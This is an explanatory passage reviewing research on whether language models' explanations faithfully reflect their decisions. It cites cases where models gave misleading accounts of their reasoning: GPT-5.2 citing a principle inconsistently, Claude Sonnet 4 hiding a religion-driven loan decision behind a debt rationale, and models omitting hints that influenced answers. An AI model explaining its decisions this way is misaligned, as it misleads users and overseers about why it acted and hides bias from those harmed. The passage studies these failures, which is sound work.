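Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle applies equally to both cases, so by Lipton's difference condition it can't explain why the answers differed.

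Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models label a text and then edit it just enough to change their own label. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found a similar improvement with size among the open Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary models.

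Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a more human-like explanation can be less faithful. When the models had to identify the main reasons for a label before editing the text, their edits fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but the edits changed the label less often.

Factors missing from a model's explanation can also influence its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had models judge pairs of applications that differed in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that was identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the first answer and as acceptable in the second. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the sentence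 changed the decision, the model gave religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes information that the answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither.

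Reading the reasoning may not help much, though. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) asked 80 people which of four sentences in a model's reasoning would change a later sentence if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier statement of that distance did not change it, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did.

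Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special access to how it makes decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. Mayne and colleagues tested for such access by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points better on their measure. This advantage was small but appeared in all five families.

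*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation of an answer in a separate computation after the answer. If the explanation omits a cause, nobody can tell from the text alone whether that computation used the cause without naming it. Finding out requires looking inside the model. Even then, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers have no directly observable standard of faithfulness, and their measures capture different notions of it.

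### When everyday wording helps and when it misleads

Ehsan and colleagues base their argument for human-like explanations on the fact that people often have limited access to their own reasons. When pressed, people make up plausible ones, and others accept these as some insight into their minds. Rastogi cites an experiment in which researchers handed people a photograph of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the rest justified a choice they had never made.

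The comparison has a limit. An invented human reason is still a reasonable guess about why a person acted, because people resemble one another. It is a much poorer guess about why a Q-learning agent acted, since, as Ehsan and colleagues observe, the agent doesn't learn Frogger the way people do.

The practical advantages are more persuasive. Anyone can read such an explanation, the system produces it quickly, and a user can ask a follow-up question. An unfaithful explanation may also contain true information about the situation. If there were cars to the left and in front, an onlooker who missed them has learned something useful about the game, though not about the agent.

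The danger is greatest when the output is wrong and the explanation gives only reasons to accept it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to science and mathematics questions that most participants couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answer.

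| Shown with the answer | Rated as helping to understand how the AI got there | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's own reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

A different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, yet people rated the one-sided arguments as the best guide to how R1 had reached its answers, and R1's own reasoning as the worst. The arguments for and against have an explicit foil, that the answer is wrong, and people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in acceptance come from only a few judgments and need a larger study. The differences in perceived helpfulness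 are much bigger.

The harm an invented explanation can do also depends on its purpose. Someone watching a game loses little if the frog's reasons are invented. A loan applicant who reads that her debts were too high may spend a year paying them off. If the model would have approved her loan with the same debts had her application included one more sentence about her religion, the explanation has hidden her best ground for a complaint, and she would have been better off without one.
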